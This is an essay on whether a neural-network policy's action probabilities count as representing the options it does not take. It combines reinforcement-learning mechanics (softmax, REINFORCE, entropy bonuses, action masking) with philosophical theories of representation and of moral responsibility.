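# Whether a Trained Policy's Action Distribution Amounts to Representing Its Options

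## The question and the terms it needs

A trained neural network steers a small robot through a maze. At one junction it assigns a probability of 0.7 to turning left and 0.3 to turning right, and the robot turns left. These probabilities are consistent with the network representing a right turn as something the robot could have done, but also with the network merely tending to the left, as a badly balanced shopping trolley does.

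Many machines work this way, from programs that play board games to the large language models behind chatbots. Each turns a situation into scores over possible next moves, and the people who use them readily describe this as deliberation, saying that the model "considered" refusing or that the chess program "could have" given up the knight. Whether such talk is true depends partly on what happens inside the network, which experiments can investigate, and partly on the philosophical question of what a system must do to count as representing an option. Here, an option is an action that an agent can take in its present situation, and an unchosen option is one that the agent had and did not take.

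### From scores to actions

A neural network takes in numbers (for the robot, the pixels of a camera image) and turns them into output numbers through many steps of multiplication and addition, using a large set of stored numbers called weights. The numbers it computes in between are its activations. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs serve some purpose, such as getting the robot to the exit.

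A policy is a rule that maps a situation to probabilities over actions. In the robot's case the trained network is the policy, and the pair of numbers at the junction is its action distribution there. The network does not produce probabilities directly. Its last layer produces one raw score for each action, a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

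p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

where z_a is the logit of action a and the sum runs over all the actions. Take three actions with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the logits were 1002, 1001 and 1000, the probabilities would be exactly the same. Only the differences count, and any two logits about 0.85 apart will yield the 0.7 and 0.3 of the junction. A logit of 2, taken alone, therefore tells nobody whether the action is a good one.

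Another piece of code picks the action. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, the robot will turn right about three times in ten at junctions identical to this one. If it always takes the most probable action, the robot will never turn right there, whether the probability of turning right is 0.3 or 0.1.

A language model is also a policy. Its situation is the text so far, and each action is a single token, a unit of text that is often a word or a fragment of one. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, softmax converts these logits into probabilities, and the code picks one token and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. The options that people care about, such as refusing a request or complying with it, usually take many tokens to carry out, so it is less obvious that a probability over the next token is a probability over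 an option at all.

Some systems compute an action value, written Q(s,a), which is an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows a given policy. Reward is a number assigned during training, such as 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. Unlike a lone logit, an action value can be wrong. For example, a Q(junction, right) of 0.4 is too low if robots that turn right there and then follow the policy reach the exit nine times in ten.

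Nobody can tell from an action distribution which kind of number produced it. *Learning to Act*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning, describes choosing actions with probabilities given by a softmax over their Q values. Action values of 2, 1 and 0, put through the formula above, give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, just as the free-floating logits did. The chapter also describes a cruder rule, ε-greedy, which takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise, and criticizes it for treating every action except the best alike. Suppose a programmer sets the random share at 0.6, far higher than usual, in a robot that can turn left or right, and left looks better. The robot chooses left outright 40% of the time and picks evenly between the two the other 60%, so the probabilities are 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right. The 0.3 is half of a constant that the programmer typed in,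 and it would stay at 0.3 whether the right-hand passage led to a slower route or to a pit, as long as left still looked better.

Look-ahead means computing the consequences of later moves before choosing the present one. A noughts-and-crosses program looks ahead if, before playing the centre, it works out that its opponent could reply in a corner and that it could then take an edge. If it compares several such sequences, it is searching. Far-sighted play alone is weak evidence of look-ahead or search. A program that has only learned how promising each position is can set traps several moves deep for a careless opponent without computing the sequence, because the values it learned for earlier positions already reflect later results.

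### Differential dispositions

A loaded die lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time. The lead inside it fixes a probability for every face, including the five that do not come up on a given throw. No one would say that the lead represents the two, or that a die that lands on six considered the two and rejected it. The die has a differential disposition, meaning a tendency to produce some outcomes rather than others. Such a tendency may involve no internal state about the outcomes not produced.

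A thermostat is a slightly harder case. As the room cools, a metal strip in the thermostat bends until it closes a contact and turns on the heating. The device is disposed to keep the room near 20 degrees rather than 15. It arguably has a crude state about something, since the bend of the strip tracks the room's current temperature. But no part of it is about the alternative, the 15-degree room that would result if the heating stayed off. So a system can have an internal state about its actual surroundings without having one about the course it does not take.

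Something with a differential disposition may also have more than that. A driver who has thought hard about both roads and prefers the left one also tends to go left. She, the die and the robot all have a differential disposition, and the question is whether the robot also has any of what the driver has beyond it.

The network differs from the die in a way that could matter, because it computes the 0.3 probability of turning right and holds it in a place reserved for that action. Nothing in the die computes the one-in-ten chance of a two, which an observer has to estimate from many throws. Someone inclined to find representation here will point out that the network's number belongs to one particular action and is present even when the robot goes left. A sceptic will answer that the number is just part of the mechanism that moves the wheels, as a lead weight is part of what makes a die land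 as it does, and that reserving a place for each output does not make the number held there about anything. The answer depends on how much one requires of a representation, and the possible requirements fall into five groups, concerning content, outcome, use, availability and ownership.

### Belief in alternatives, and blame

The question is interesting partly because of the theory of moral responsibility. Philosophers usually hold that a person is responsible for an act only if she meets a control condition, which concerns how free she was, and an epistemic condition, which concerns what she knew or believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) divides the epistemic condition into awareness of the act, of its moral significance, of its consequences and of alternatives to it. In its example, John presses a wall button that starts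 a treadmill, and Mary falls and breaks an arm. If awareness of alternatives is required, John is to blame only if he believed he had a permissible alternative, such as leaving the button alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* also lists the belief that an act has an alternative as a candidate requirement, though most of the debate it surveys is about awareness of wrongdoing.

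The awareness-of-alternatives condition is the claim that an agent is blameworthy for an act only if it believed another course was open to it. Neil Levy states it in *Hard Luck* (2011). He allows that agents may not need real access to alternatives, but holds that we can fairly blame them only if they thought they had alternatives and "understood the significance of these alternatives".

Carolina Sartorio denies this. Sartorio (2020), in *Papers*, her annotated list of publications, sums up a chapter of 2017 as arguing that being blameworthy does not require the belief that one could have done otherwise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the argument, it varies a type of case due to Harry Frankfurt: the agent believes, or even knows, that she cannot do otherwise, and Sartorio holds that she can be to blame all the same, as long as that belief does not interfere with her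 deliberation about the wrong act. (In the classic version a bystander stands ready to force the agent's hand if she wavers; she never wavers, so he never steps in.)

According to Bailey's review, Levy argues in *Hard Luck* that people have too little control over their beliefs, including those his condition requires, to be fairly blamed for them, and hence for anything. Someone could accept the condition without accepting that conclusion, for instance by holding that people have more control over their beliefs than Levy supposes.

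If Levy is right, a machine with no state about its unchosen options cannot be blameworthy, however harmful its output, but on Sartorio's view the lack of such a state would not by itself rule out blame. Under either view, finding such a state would not show that the machine was blameworthy, because the machine would also have to meet the control condition and have the other kinds of awareness.

Believing that one has an alternative is also different from having one. The older and better-known requirement on responsibility, the Principle of Alternative Possibilities, concerns having one. Under this principle, a person is responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) illustrates the difference with two smokers. Fred feels that he can resist a cigarette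 but smokes anyway, and he could not in fact have resisted. Fanny feels too weak to resist and smokes too, but she could have held out with a little effort. The robot can make a mistake like Fred's. If someone has bricked up the right-hand passage since training ended, the network may still assign a probability of 0.3 to a right turn that the robot can no longer make.

The condition might require either of two sorts of belief that philosophers distinguish. An occurrent belief is one a person consciously thinks, considers or feels at the time, while a dispositional belief is one that would become conscious under the right circumstances. Those who require occurrent belief argue, as Levy did in a 2009 paper, that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could reach by explicit reasoning, and that nobody reasons explicitly from a consideration she is unaware of. Those who accept dispositional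 belief reply that a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds the infant the wrong food seems to be at fault, even though the allergy never crossed her mind. They add that if occurrent belief were required, people could escape blame by taking care not to think about what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Levy on both sides, citing his 2011 book for the first view and his work from 2013 and 2014 for the second.

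The choice between occurrent and dispositional belief makes a large difference for machines. Occurrent belief, so defined, involves consciousness, and measuring action probabilities provides no evidence about that. Dispositional belief requires less, but despite the similar names, it still requires more than a differential disposition. The babysitter's dormant belief is about the allergy and can be true or false, unlike the die's lean towards six, which is not about anything.

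A smaller dispute between Levy and his reviewer, Bailey, shows how easily ordinary phrasing can suggest that an agent represented an alternative. Levy holds that responsibility is contrastive, meaning that one is responsible for doing A rather than B. Bailey tries out a deflationary account, on which "Jones did A rather than B" means only that Jones did A and did not do B, and he expects Levy to find it too thin. This account applies even to dice, since a die that shows a six has, in this sense, come up six rather than two. "The robot turned left rather than right" may therefore be true whether or not anything in the network represented the right-hand turn.

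### Reading and changing a network's activations

If researchers cannot tell from the action distribution whether a policy represents its options, they have to look at the activations that produce the distribution. Their two main tools are probes and interventions.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a network's activations. For the maze robot, a researcher could record the activations at several thousand junctions, label each record by whether the right-hand passage leads to a dead end, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe does well on junctions left out of its training, the activations carry information about where a right turn leads, including at junctions where the robot goes left. The researcher couldn't learn this from the 0.3 alone, though the network may not use the information.

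In an intervention, a researcher changes a network's activations while it runs to see how its output changes. One common form, activation patching, replaces some activations with those recorded on a different input. Suppose two mazes are identical except that the right-hand passage is a dead end in maze A and leads to the exit in maze B. The researcher runs the network on maze B but overwrites a chosen group of activations with those from maze A. If the probability of turning right drops sharply, those activations help to set it. If the probability does not change, either the information about the passage is elsewhere in the network or the network does not use it to choose a turn.

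## What it takes to represent an option

Even if a probe and an intervention show that the maze robot has information about the right-hand passage and uses it to choose a turn, someone could still doubt that the robot represents the passage. Smoke carries information about fire and sets off alarms, but smoke is not a thought about fire. Cognitive scientists mean something more by a mental representation. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) defines it as an entity inside a system that stands for something else, often something outside the system. Philosophers disagree about what makes an inner state stand for anything, and their answers affect what it would take for a state to stand for a right turn that the robot never makes.

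### When an inner state represents anything

Several of the best-known accounts of representation appeal to function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories hold that a state's content, or what it is about, depends at least partly on functions, in the sense in which biologists say the pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin. A state whose function is to track something can misrepresent it, just as a gland can fail to perform its function.

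Fred Dretske developed one such theory in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). According to Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993), the theory starts from natural signs. An inner state indicates a condition if, given the state and certain fixed background circumstances, the probability that the condition holds is one. Unlike a representation, an indicator in this sense cannot be wrong. For Dretske, an indicator becomes a representation when it comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates. It then has the function of indicating that condition, and it can fail to perform that function. For example, a rat that gets food for pressing a bar while a light is on already has a perceptual state that indicates the light is on. Conditioning links this state to pressing the bar because of what the state indicates. If a stray reflection later produces the same state while the light is off,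 the rat misrepresents the light as being on.

Training a network looks much like the recruitment Dretske describes. If certain activations occur when the right-hand passage is a dead end, and training makes them reduce the probability of a right turn for that reason, there is a good case that they represent a dead end on the right. Unlike the dead end, though, an untaken right turn does not exist when the activations occur. A state that also occurs when the robot goes left does not indicate a right turn, so on Dretske's theory any content about the unchosen action must come through facts about the robot's present surroundings.

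Ludwig thinks the theory fails, partly because beliefs have no fixed effect on behaviour. A man who believes that someone has insulted him may hit back, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants, so a link to one particular movement seems unable to give his belief its content. Ludwig also objects that a state acquires its function only once it already causes the behaviour, so the function cannot explain why the state causes it. This second objection concerns whether content explains behaviour, and a state might have content even if its content explains no behaviour. The first is more damaging where options are concerned. Knowing that a passage leads to water should send a thirsty animal down it but make little difference to one that has just drunk, so a state that can only discourage turning right does not seem much like knowledge of a passage.

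Ruth Millikan's theory better accommodates actions that do not happen. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), she borrows Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can either describe what is in the bag or direct the shopper. If the list and the bag differ, the list is wrong when it is used as an inventory, but the bag's contents are wrong when it is used as a shopping list. Millikan argues that simple signals can describe and direct at once. A hen's food call both describes (there is food here) and directs (come and eat), and her chicks can respond without first forming a belief about the food and combining it with a desire to eat.

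For Millikan, perceiving that one could climb a rock or squeeze through a gap is partly directive. She argues that a state representing a possible action serves its function only when the animal acts on it, and that an animal would have no reason to represent possible actions if it never went on to perform any. A directive state need not succeed often. Most desires may go unfulfilled, and the eyeblink reflex may fire uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. On this theory, a state in a robot whose function is to produce a right turn is about a right turn even when the robot goes left. Millikan also cites evidence from Marc Jeannerod that imagining a movement and making it partly involve the same area of the brain. One of his suggestions is that people imagine an action without performing it by inhibiting the usual connections to the motor pathways.

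This is perhaps the simplest account of how a state could be about an untaken action, but it does not explain how a state could represent that action as possible. The instruction "Come and eat" does not include the claim that the chicks are able to come. Likewise, a state with the content "turn right" is not yet a belief that a right turn is possible.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, bases a third account on the tasks a system performs. A task function is, roughly, an outcome that a system produces robustly and that natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilized. In Egan's summary, a state of such a system represents if it has an exploitable relation to features of the environment that matter for the task, and if the system processes it by an algorithm crucial to performing the task. The relation may be a correlation or a structural correspondence,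 in which relations among inner states match relations among things outside, as distances on a map match distances on the ground.

One of Shea's case studies comes close to representing an unchosen option. Rats have place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each become active when the rat is at a particular place. According to Shea, the rat can also activate sequences of these cells without moving, until a sequence connects its position to a place where it has found food. It then takes the shortest such route. A cell active in one of these sequences neither describes where the rat is nor directs it to go anywhere. Shea suggests that the cell's content may be something like "suppose you were at x", and the next cell's "y would be nearby". He leaves open the possibility that the cell picks out a location without describing it. On either reading, the links between cells describe real spatial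 relations. If the rat activates the sequences for two routes and takes the shorter, it had states about the longer one that were not just a tendency to take it.

Shea sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, so meeting his conditions would not show that a system believes anything about the routes it does not take.

### Ramsey's objection

In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) complains that cognitive scientists identify representations far too easily, and that the word has come to mean little more than an "inner" or "causally relevant" state. He compares the situation to astronomy after Copernicus. Solid celestial spheres had explained how the stars kept their places while circling the Earth. Copernicus held that the stars were still and the Earth turned, which left the spheres with nothing to explain, yet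 he kept them. Ramsey argues that researchers who moved from symbol-manipulating programs to neural networks similarly kept talking about representations, although in most of the newer theories the inner states they call representations serve some other function.

Ramsey's job description challenge requires anyone who calls a state a representation to explain how it functions as one inside the system. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, quotes him as requiring that the state's content be "in some way pertinent to how it is used". Ramsey thinks that mere receptors, states that some condition reliably sets off, fail this test. Akagi (2018), in *Representation Re-construed*, gives examples of things people call representations because they respond reliably to something, including brain cells that respond to edges, frog cells that respond to flies, and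 the Venus flytrap's prey-detecting mechanism. Ramsey considers such things "relay switches". The immune system also reacts reliably to infections, and he does not think its function is to represent them.

*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* instead defends the view that a sensory state can function as a representation even if it only links one input to one output. The proposed evidence comes from changing the information the state carries without changing its causal role. For example, an engineer could leave the maze robot's dead-end detector connected to its wheels but feed the detector images of a different maze. If the robot then drove into dead ends, its earlier success would have depended on the information as well as the wiring. But a smoke alarm would also fail if someone fed it signals from another house. Defenders of the view can count the alarm's state as a representation,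 but Ramsey objects to applying the term so broadly.

Ward extends the objection from states that detect things to states that produce behaviour, which include a policy's action scores. She calls a state a trigger if it reliably brings about one specific behaviour. A motor neuron firing in the spinal cord makes a muscle more likely to contract, but in her view the firing does not represent a command to contract. A directive state represents an outcome only if it can help bring about that outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex meets this condition if it can produce grasping with different fingers or from different starting positions. The state must also contribute specifically to the outcome it represents, so the brain states that keep a person balanced do not represent throwing a ball, even though throwing requires balance.

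By Ward's standard, a number that only sets the robot's wheels to fixed speeds for a right turn is a trigger. A state that could get the robot into the right-hand passage by turning, reversing or going round an obstacle would more plausibly represent entering the passage. Millikan is more permissive, because her theory depends on a state's function and she counts even a hen's food call as a representation.

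Ramsey does accept that a system represents something when it contains a model of that thing and uses the model to work out facts about it, as a navigator does with a chart. Shea's rat would be a natural candidate. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, doubts that this settles the matter. He argues that philosophers can understand structural representation in several ways, and that it is not clear that any of them can both justify talk of representation and keep that talk from becoming trivial.

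A receptor responds to something present, so an action that never happens cannot activate one. A state about an unchosen action must therefore get its content in another way, such as by having the function of producing the action or by being part of a model of what the action would lead to. Ward's and Ramsey's tests apply to these cases.

### What an option adds

In *The Agentive Modalities* (2015), John Maier takes the idea of an option from decision theory, treats it as basic to the theory of agency, and explains abilities in terms of options. Serving is an option for a tennis player who stands at the baseline with a racket and a ball. On a train without her racket, she still has the general ability to serve, but not the option.

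An option involves a particular agent, for whom the action is open in her present situation, so a state about serving need not be a state about an option. People also ordinarily choose between options by comparing what would come of them. These features suggest five requirements on representing an unchosen option, concerning content, outcome, use, availability and ownership. The requirements draw on several theories, but they are meant for comparing very different systems and are not a settled theory. For another purpose it might be better to merge some of them or add more.

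To meet the content requirement, a system must have an internal state that is about a particular action it does not take. For example, two robots might both turn left 70% of the time and right otherwise. The first draws a random number and then starts the turn that the number selects. The second prepares a routine for each turn that would get it into the passage even if the floor were slippery or something lay in the way, and then draws a random number to select which routine to run. An observer who recorded their turns could not tell the robots apart, but when both go left, only the second has had a state whose function was to get it into the right-hand passage.

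The outcome requirement is that the state also carries information about what would follow if the system took the action. A system can prepare an action without this information. Suppose two robots each prepare both turns and pick one at random. One has a camera pointing down the right-hand passage and tags its right-turn routine "dead end after three metres". The other attaches no tag. Only the tagged routine can be wrong about where a right turn leads, for example if the apparent wall is a curtain, because only it carries information about the outcome. That information must be linked to the action, because a picture of a wall somewhere in the maze would describe the robot's surroundings but not what a right turn would lead to.

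The use requirement is that the state affects which action the system selects, in the way its content would warrant. Suppose both robots have the tag. One turns right less often when the tag reads "dead end" and more often when it reads "exit". The other only records the tag in a log for an engineer to read. Only the first robot meets the requirement. If writing "dead end" drained power from the right wheel and made the robot veer right, the tag would influence the choice, but not because of what it means, so the requirement would not be met.

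Dretske would deny that the tag in the log was a representation for the robot, since it never controlled anything. On his theory, a state gets its content partly from how it is used. It still helps to list information and use separately, because a probe may find information about an action that the network doesn't use.

An option can influence a choice without being chosen, and that influence still counts as use. Shea describes directive states that call for incompatible actions and compete for control. The relative strength of each state is how likely it is to bring about its outcome when the others are present. The robot's 0.3 probability of turning right looks rather like such a strength, and this may be the best argument that action probabilities represent options. But the strength has to belong to a state that already has the content "turn right", and we can't infer from the probability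 alone that such a state exists.

The two remaining requirements come mainly from work on human deliberation. In *An Essay on Free Will*, Peter van Inwagen (1983) imagines someone in a room with two doors who believes that one is locked but has no idea which. The person can wonder which door is locked and try the handles. Van Inwagen argues that the person cannot deliberate about which door to leave by, because deliberating between two actions involves believing that each is possible.

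To meet the availability requirement, a state must mark the action as open and be capable of being wrong about that. Two robots might both score each turn by where it would lead. One also uses its sensors to record which turns it can currently make, and ignores the rest. The other scores every turn on a fixed list. They behave alike at an ordinary junction. If someone fits a clean pane of glass across the right-hand passage, both robots may drive into it, but only the one with the record had a state that wrongly marked the turn as open. Likewise, the robot facing a bricked-up passage makes the same mistake as Fred the smoker only if something inside it marked the turn as open.

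Shea's rat may partly meet this requirement. On his account, the link between two place cells can represent that an animal at one place could move directly to the other, and a new wall between the places would make that representation false.

Philosophers disagree about how much "open" has to mean. Van Inwagen thinks that if everything people do follows from the past and the laws of nature, nobody can ever do otherwise. If he is right, and if "open" means what he takes it to mean, a deterministic robot that marked two turns as open would always be wrong about at least one of them. Kapitan's *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (1986) defends a weaker reading, on which an action is open relative to what the agent believes. Pereboom's *A Compatibilist Account of the Epistemic Conditions on Rational Deliberation* (2008) also gives conditions that a believer in determinism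 could meet. Roughly, nothing the agent regards as settled may rule out either action, and she must believe of each that if she judged it best, she would normally do it as a result. The person in van Inwagen's room does not meet the second condition, because he cannot believe of each door that deciding on it would get him through. Nelkin's *Deliberative Alternatives* (2004) likewise denies that rational deliberators must believe they have undetermined alternatives, and instead emphasizes that they see their deliberation as explaining which action they take.

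Pereboom's reading suits machines better, because a deterministic robot's record that a turn is open could be true or false depending on whether selecting the turn would get the robot into the passage. Hsiao argues in *Epistemic Opacity and the Question of AI Responsibility* that nobody is in a position to know whether any agent, human or artificial, has genuine alternatives. Even if Hsiao is right, researchers could find out whether a system marks its actions as open, because the requirement concerns the system's state, not whether that state is correct.

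The ownership requirement is that the state marks the action as open to the system itself, not just to someone. John Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack. He believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he stopped and attended to his own cart only when he realized that he was the shopper.

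A warehouse robot numbered 7 could show the same difference. It receives a table of every robot's position and currently open turns, reads row 7 and takes the best turn listed there. In one version, a programmer has fixed the look-up at row 7. In another, the robot finds its row by matching its own position to one in the table. Both versions choose the same turns until the warehouse renumbers its fleet. After that, the robot with the fixed look-up chooses among turns open to a different robot.

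Perry also gives a reason not to require an explicit marker in every case. In *Thought without Representation* (1986), he imagines people who talk only about the weather where they live, and who therefore need no concept of that place to say that it is raining. A robot alone in a maze might be in a similar position, since every turn it registers is one it could take. This reasoning does not apply to a language model, which has learned from text full of other people's options. Whether a machine could represent an option as its own without being conscious is a separate dispute.

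### Lenient, middle and demanding positions

On the lenient position, a reliable pattern of choice is enough, without a separate inner state for each option. Daniel Dennett (1987), in *The Intentional Stance*, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. In an earlier essay, he recalls a programmer who said that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. Nothing in the program's code corresponded to that thought, but the remark was a true and useful description of how it played. By the same reasoning, if the best way to predict the program is to treat it as choosing between moving its knight and keeping it back, those are options it considers. The position excludes a loaded die, because crediting it with aims does not help anyone predict its throws.

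Frank Martela (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will*, applies a similar standard to two agents built on language models. One is Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and the other is an imagined military drone. He argues that both have functional free will, which requires an agent to have goals, face genuine alternatives and control its actions through its intentions. He reasons that people cannot understand or predict what such agents do without assuming that they meet these conditions. He does not claim that their choices escape physical causation.

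The usual objection to this standard is that very different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that converses sensibly by looking up every reply in an enormous table that its programmers filled in beforehand. We could predict its replies well by treating it as a thinker, but it does not weigh one reply against another. Dennett could answer that no such table could exist, and that for real systems, good prediction across many new situations is strong evidence of suitable machinery inside. But good prediction would still not show whether that machinery includes states about particular unchosen actions. Someone who only watched the two robots could not tell which one prepares both turns and which prepares only one.

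The middle position is that a system represents an unchosen option if it meets the content, outcome and use requirements. This suits people who want to explain how a system arrives at its choices as well as predict them. Shea's account of the rat is a good model of such an explanation, since states about a longer route help to explain why the rat took the shorter one. The middle position also gives experimenters something definite to look for, because probes and interventions bear on all three requirements.

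The middle position may be too permissive. Before moving, a chess program may work out how its opponent could reply and what each reply would lead to, then use the results to choose its move. The program has and uses states about particular actions and their consequences, but the replies are options for the opponent. A defender of the middle position could count only actions that the system itself can perform. An observer could then separate the program's moves from the opponent's, but this would not show that the program itself distinguishes them.

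On the demanding position, the system has to draw the distinction, so it must also meet the availability and ownership requirements. Van Inwagen, Kapitan and Pereboom write about people who take several courses of action to be open to them, and none of them proposes a test for neural networks. Neither requirement calls for language or reflection, so the position may not ask too much of a cat deciding whether to jump onto a wall. The robot that recorded a glazed-off passage as open met the availability requirement, and the one that worked out which row of the table concerned it met the ownership requirement, both with quite simple machinery.

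Levy's condition on blame fits the demanding position. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires agents to have believed "that alternatives were available to them". The belief must be about alternatives, which is the content requirement, and "available to them" adds the availability and ownership requirements. The outcome requirement seems to apply too, since agents could hardly understand the significance of the alternatives without some idea of what would follow from each.

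The wording does not clearly include the use requirement. A driver who knows he could brake for a pedestrian but gives the thought no weight has the belief that Levy requires, and people would blame him more for ignoring it. The word "believed" may still imply use, if a state that never influenced what an agent does could not be a belief.

Meeting all five requirements might still not satisfy Levy's condition, because it requires belief, and a state can represent something without being a belief. Understanding the significance of an alternative presumably also includes understanding what matters morally about it. A robot could mark a right turn as open to it, predict where the turn would lead and take that into account, without representing that going left will hurt someone.

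## A policy that outputs only action probabilities

The simplest system to check against these requirements is a small agent whose network outputs only action probabilities. It does not estimate action values or look ahead. Programmers often train such agents with a policy-gradient method, which lets the agent act and then adjusts its weights to make rewarded actions more probable. If the agent represents the actions it does not take, it must have acquired that representation through training.

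### One step of training

REINFORCE is the classic policy-gradient method. After the agent has taken an action a and earned a reward r, REINFORCE changes the weights θ as follows:

θ ← θ + η · r · ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The learning rate, η, sets the step size. The arithmetic is easiest if the weights are the logits themselves, as in an example from Huang and Ontañón's *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020). The rule then raises the logit of the action taken by η · r · (1 − p), where p is that action's probability, and lowers every other logit by η · r times the probability of the corresponding action.

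In the earlier example, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The agent takes the first action and earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first logit rises by about 0.17, the second falls by about 0.12 and the third falls by about 0.05. The new probabilities are about 0.72, 0.20 and 0.08.

The second and third actions have lost probability although the agent has learned nothing about them. Their probabilities would have changed in the same way whether the second action would have earned a reward of 100 or wrecked the robot. Even the ratio between them has changed, since the second action was 2.7 times as probable as the third before the step and is 2.5 times as probable after it.

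Untaken actions can also gain probability for no better reason. Programmers usually subtract a number called a baseline from the reward before applying the rule. With a baseline of 2, the same reward of 1 becomes −1, so the taken action becomes less probable and the probabilities move to about 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found that a low baseline makes an agent "committal", meaning that whatever action it takes becomes more probable, good or bad. They used a variant of the method called natural policy gradient to train agents to choose between an action that earned 1 and an action that earned nothing. With a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of the runs settled on the worthless action, depending on the step size. In those runs, the better action ended up with a probability near zero because the agent had stopped trying it.

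*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, a 2021 analysis, shows that plain REINFORCE with an ordinary softmax policy cannot keep sampling a worse action forever. The expected change in an action's logit is η · p · (its reward − the policy's average reward), where η is the learning rate and p is the action's probability, so the logit of an action that beats the average tends to rise. Over thousands of steps, the agent tries most actions at some point, and the results affect their probabilities. Someone who thinks that the probabilities represent options can fairly say that a single step is too little to judge by. An action's trained probability may still carry information about it when the agent is not taking it, and whether it does depends on what the training rewards.

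### What a probability indicates

Suppose that training maximizes expected reward and nothing else, and that two actions earn 1 and 0.99. A policy that takes the first action with probability p earns p + 0.99(1 − p) on average, which is greatest when p is 1. The best policy therefore never takes the second action, just as it never would if that action earned −100. Its probabilities show which action is best but not how much worse the others are. Earlier in training, a low probability partly reflects how long training has run.

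Programmers often add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over several actions. It keeps the agent from settling too early. The training then maximizes

Σ p(a)Q(a) + α · H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

H is the entropy, which is greatest when all actions are equally probable, and α sets how much the spread is worth. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives log p(a) = Q(a)/α + a constant. The best policy is therefore

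p(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/α)

This is softmax with Q(a)/α in place of the logits. With α at 0.1, actions worth 1 and 0.99 get probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.48. If the second action is worth nothing, its probability drops to less than one in ten thousand. The probability of an untaken action now depends on what the action would bring. Anyone who knows α can even work backwards, because the difference in value between two actions is α times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. (In a task with many steps, Q must also count the bonuses still to come.)

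This partly meets the outcome requirement, though, as with logits, only the differences are informative. A ratio of 2.7 between two probabilities means a value difference of 1 if α is 1, but 0.1 if α is 0.1. On Shea's account, a correlation with relative value might well be enough for representation if training produced it and the agent's choices exploit it. By Ward's standard, a probability could still be a mere trigger for a movement, however well it tracked that movement's value.

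In games against an opponent, a policy may need to spread its probabilities to avoid being exploited. A rock-paper-scissors player who plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time will lose on average to someone who always plays paper, because paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Only an even spread, an example of what game theorists call a mixed strategy, leaves an opponent nothing to exploit. If a policy has learned to play each move a third of the time, the even spread is its strategy and not a sign of hesitation, though an untrained network with equal logits produces the same output.

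If a win with rock counts double in rock-paper-scissors, the strategy that nobody can exploit is to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Against an opponent who plays this way, all three moves earn zero on average, so anyone who applied the entropy formula would wrongly conclude that paper was worth more than rock. It is also unclear what the unchosen options are. If the policy has in effect selected a mixture, the alternatives include other mixtures, such as playing each move a third of the time, and no slot in the output layer corresponds to any of them.

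### Slots for moves the agent cannot make

A network's output layer has the same slots in every situation, though the moves available to the agent change. According to Huang and Ontañón, one version of the video game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 actions, many of which are impossible at any given moment. For example, the agent can't buy an item without enough gold. In their experiments, an agent playing a small strategy game picked a unit to command by selecting a square on the map. The largest map had 576 squares, and usually only two held a unit the agent could command.

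The usual remedy is invalid-action masking. Before the softmax, code outside the network replaces the logit of every impossible move with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000. If four actions have equal logits and the third is impossible, the probabilities go from 0.25 each to 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. Masking also stops training from adjusting the third logit in that situation. The network's own logit for the impossible move can take any value, since it doesn't affect the probabilities.

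Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask that restricted which units they could select, then removed the mask. On the largest map, the average reward fell from 40 to about 17, and the agents tried to command an invalid unit about 150 times in games of at most 200 steps. They still played better on that map than agents trained with penalties for invalid moves, so they had learned something useful, but they had not learned which selections were invalid.

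The existence of an output slot for an action therefore doesn't show that the policy represents that action as an option. The mask separates open moves from closed ones and affects the choice, but it belongs to the surrounding code. Even if that code is counted as part of the agent, a mask computed directly from the rules of a game can hardly be wrong about the game, and the availability condition requires a state that could be wrong.

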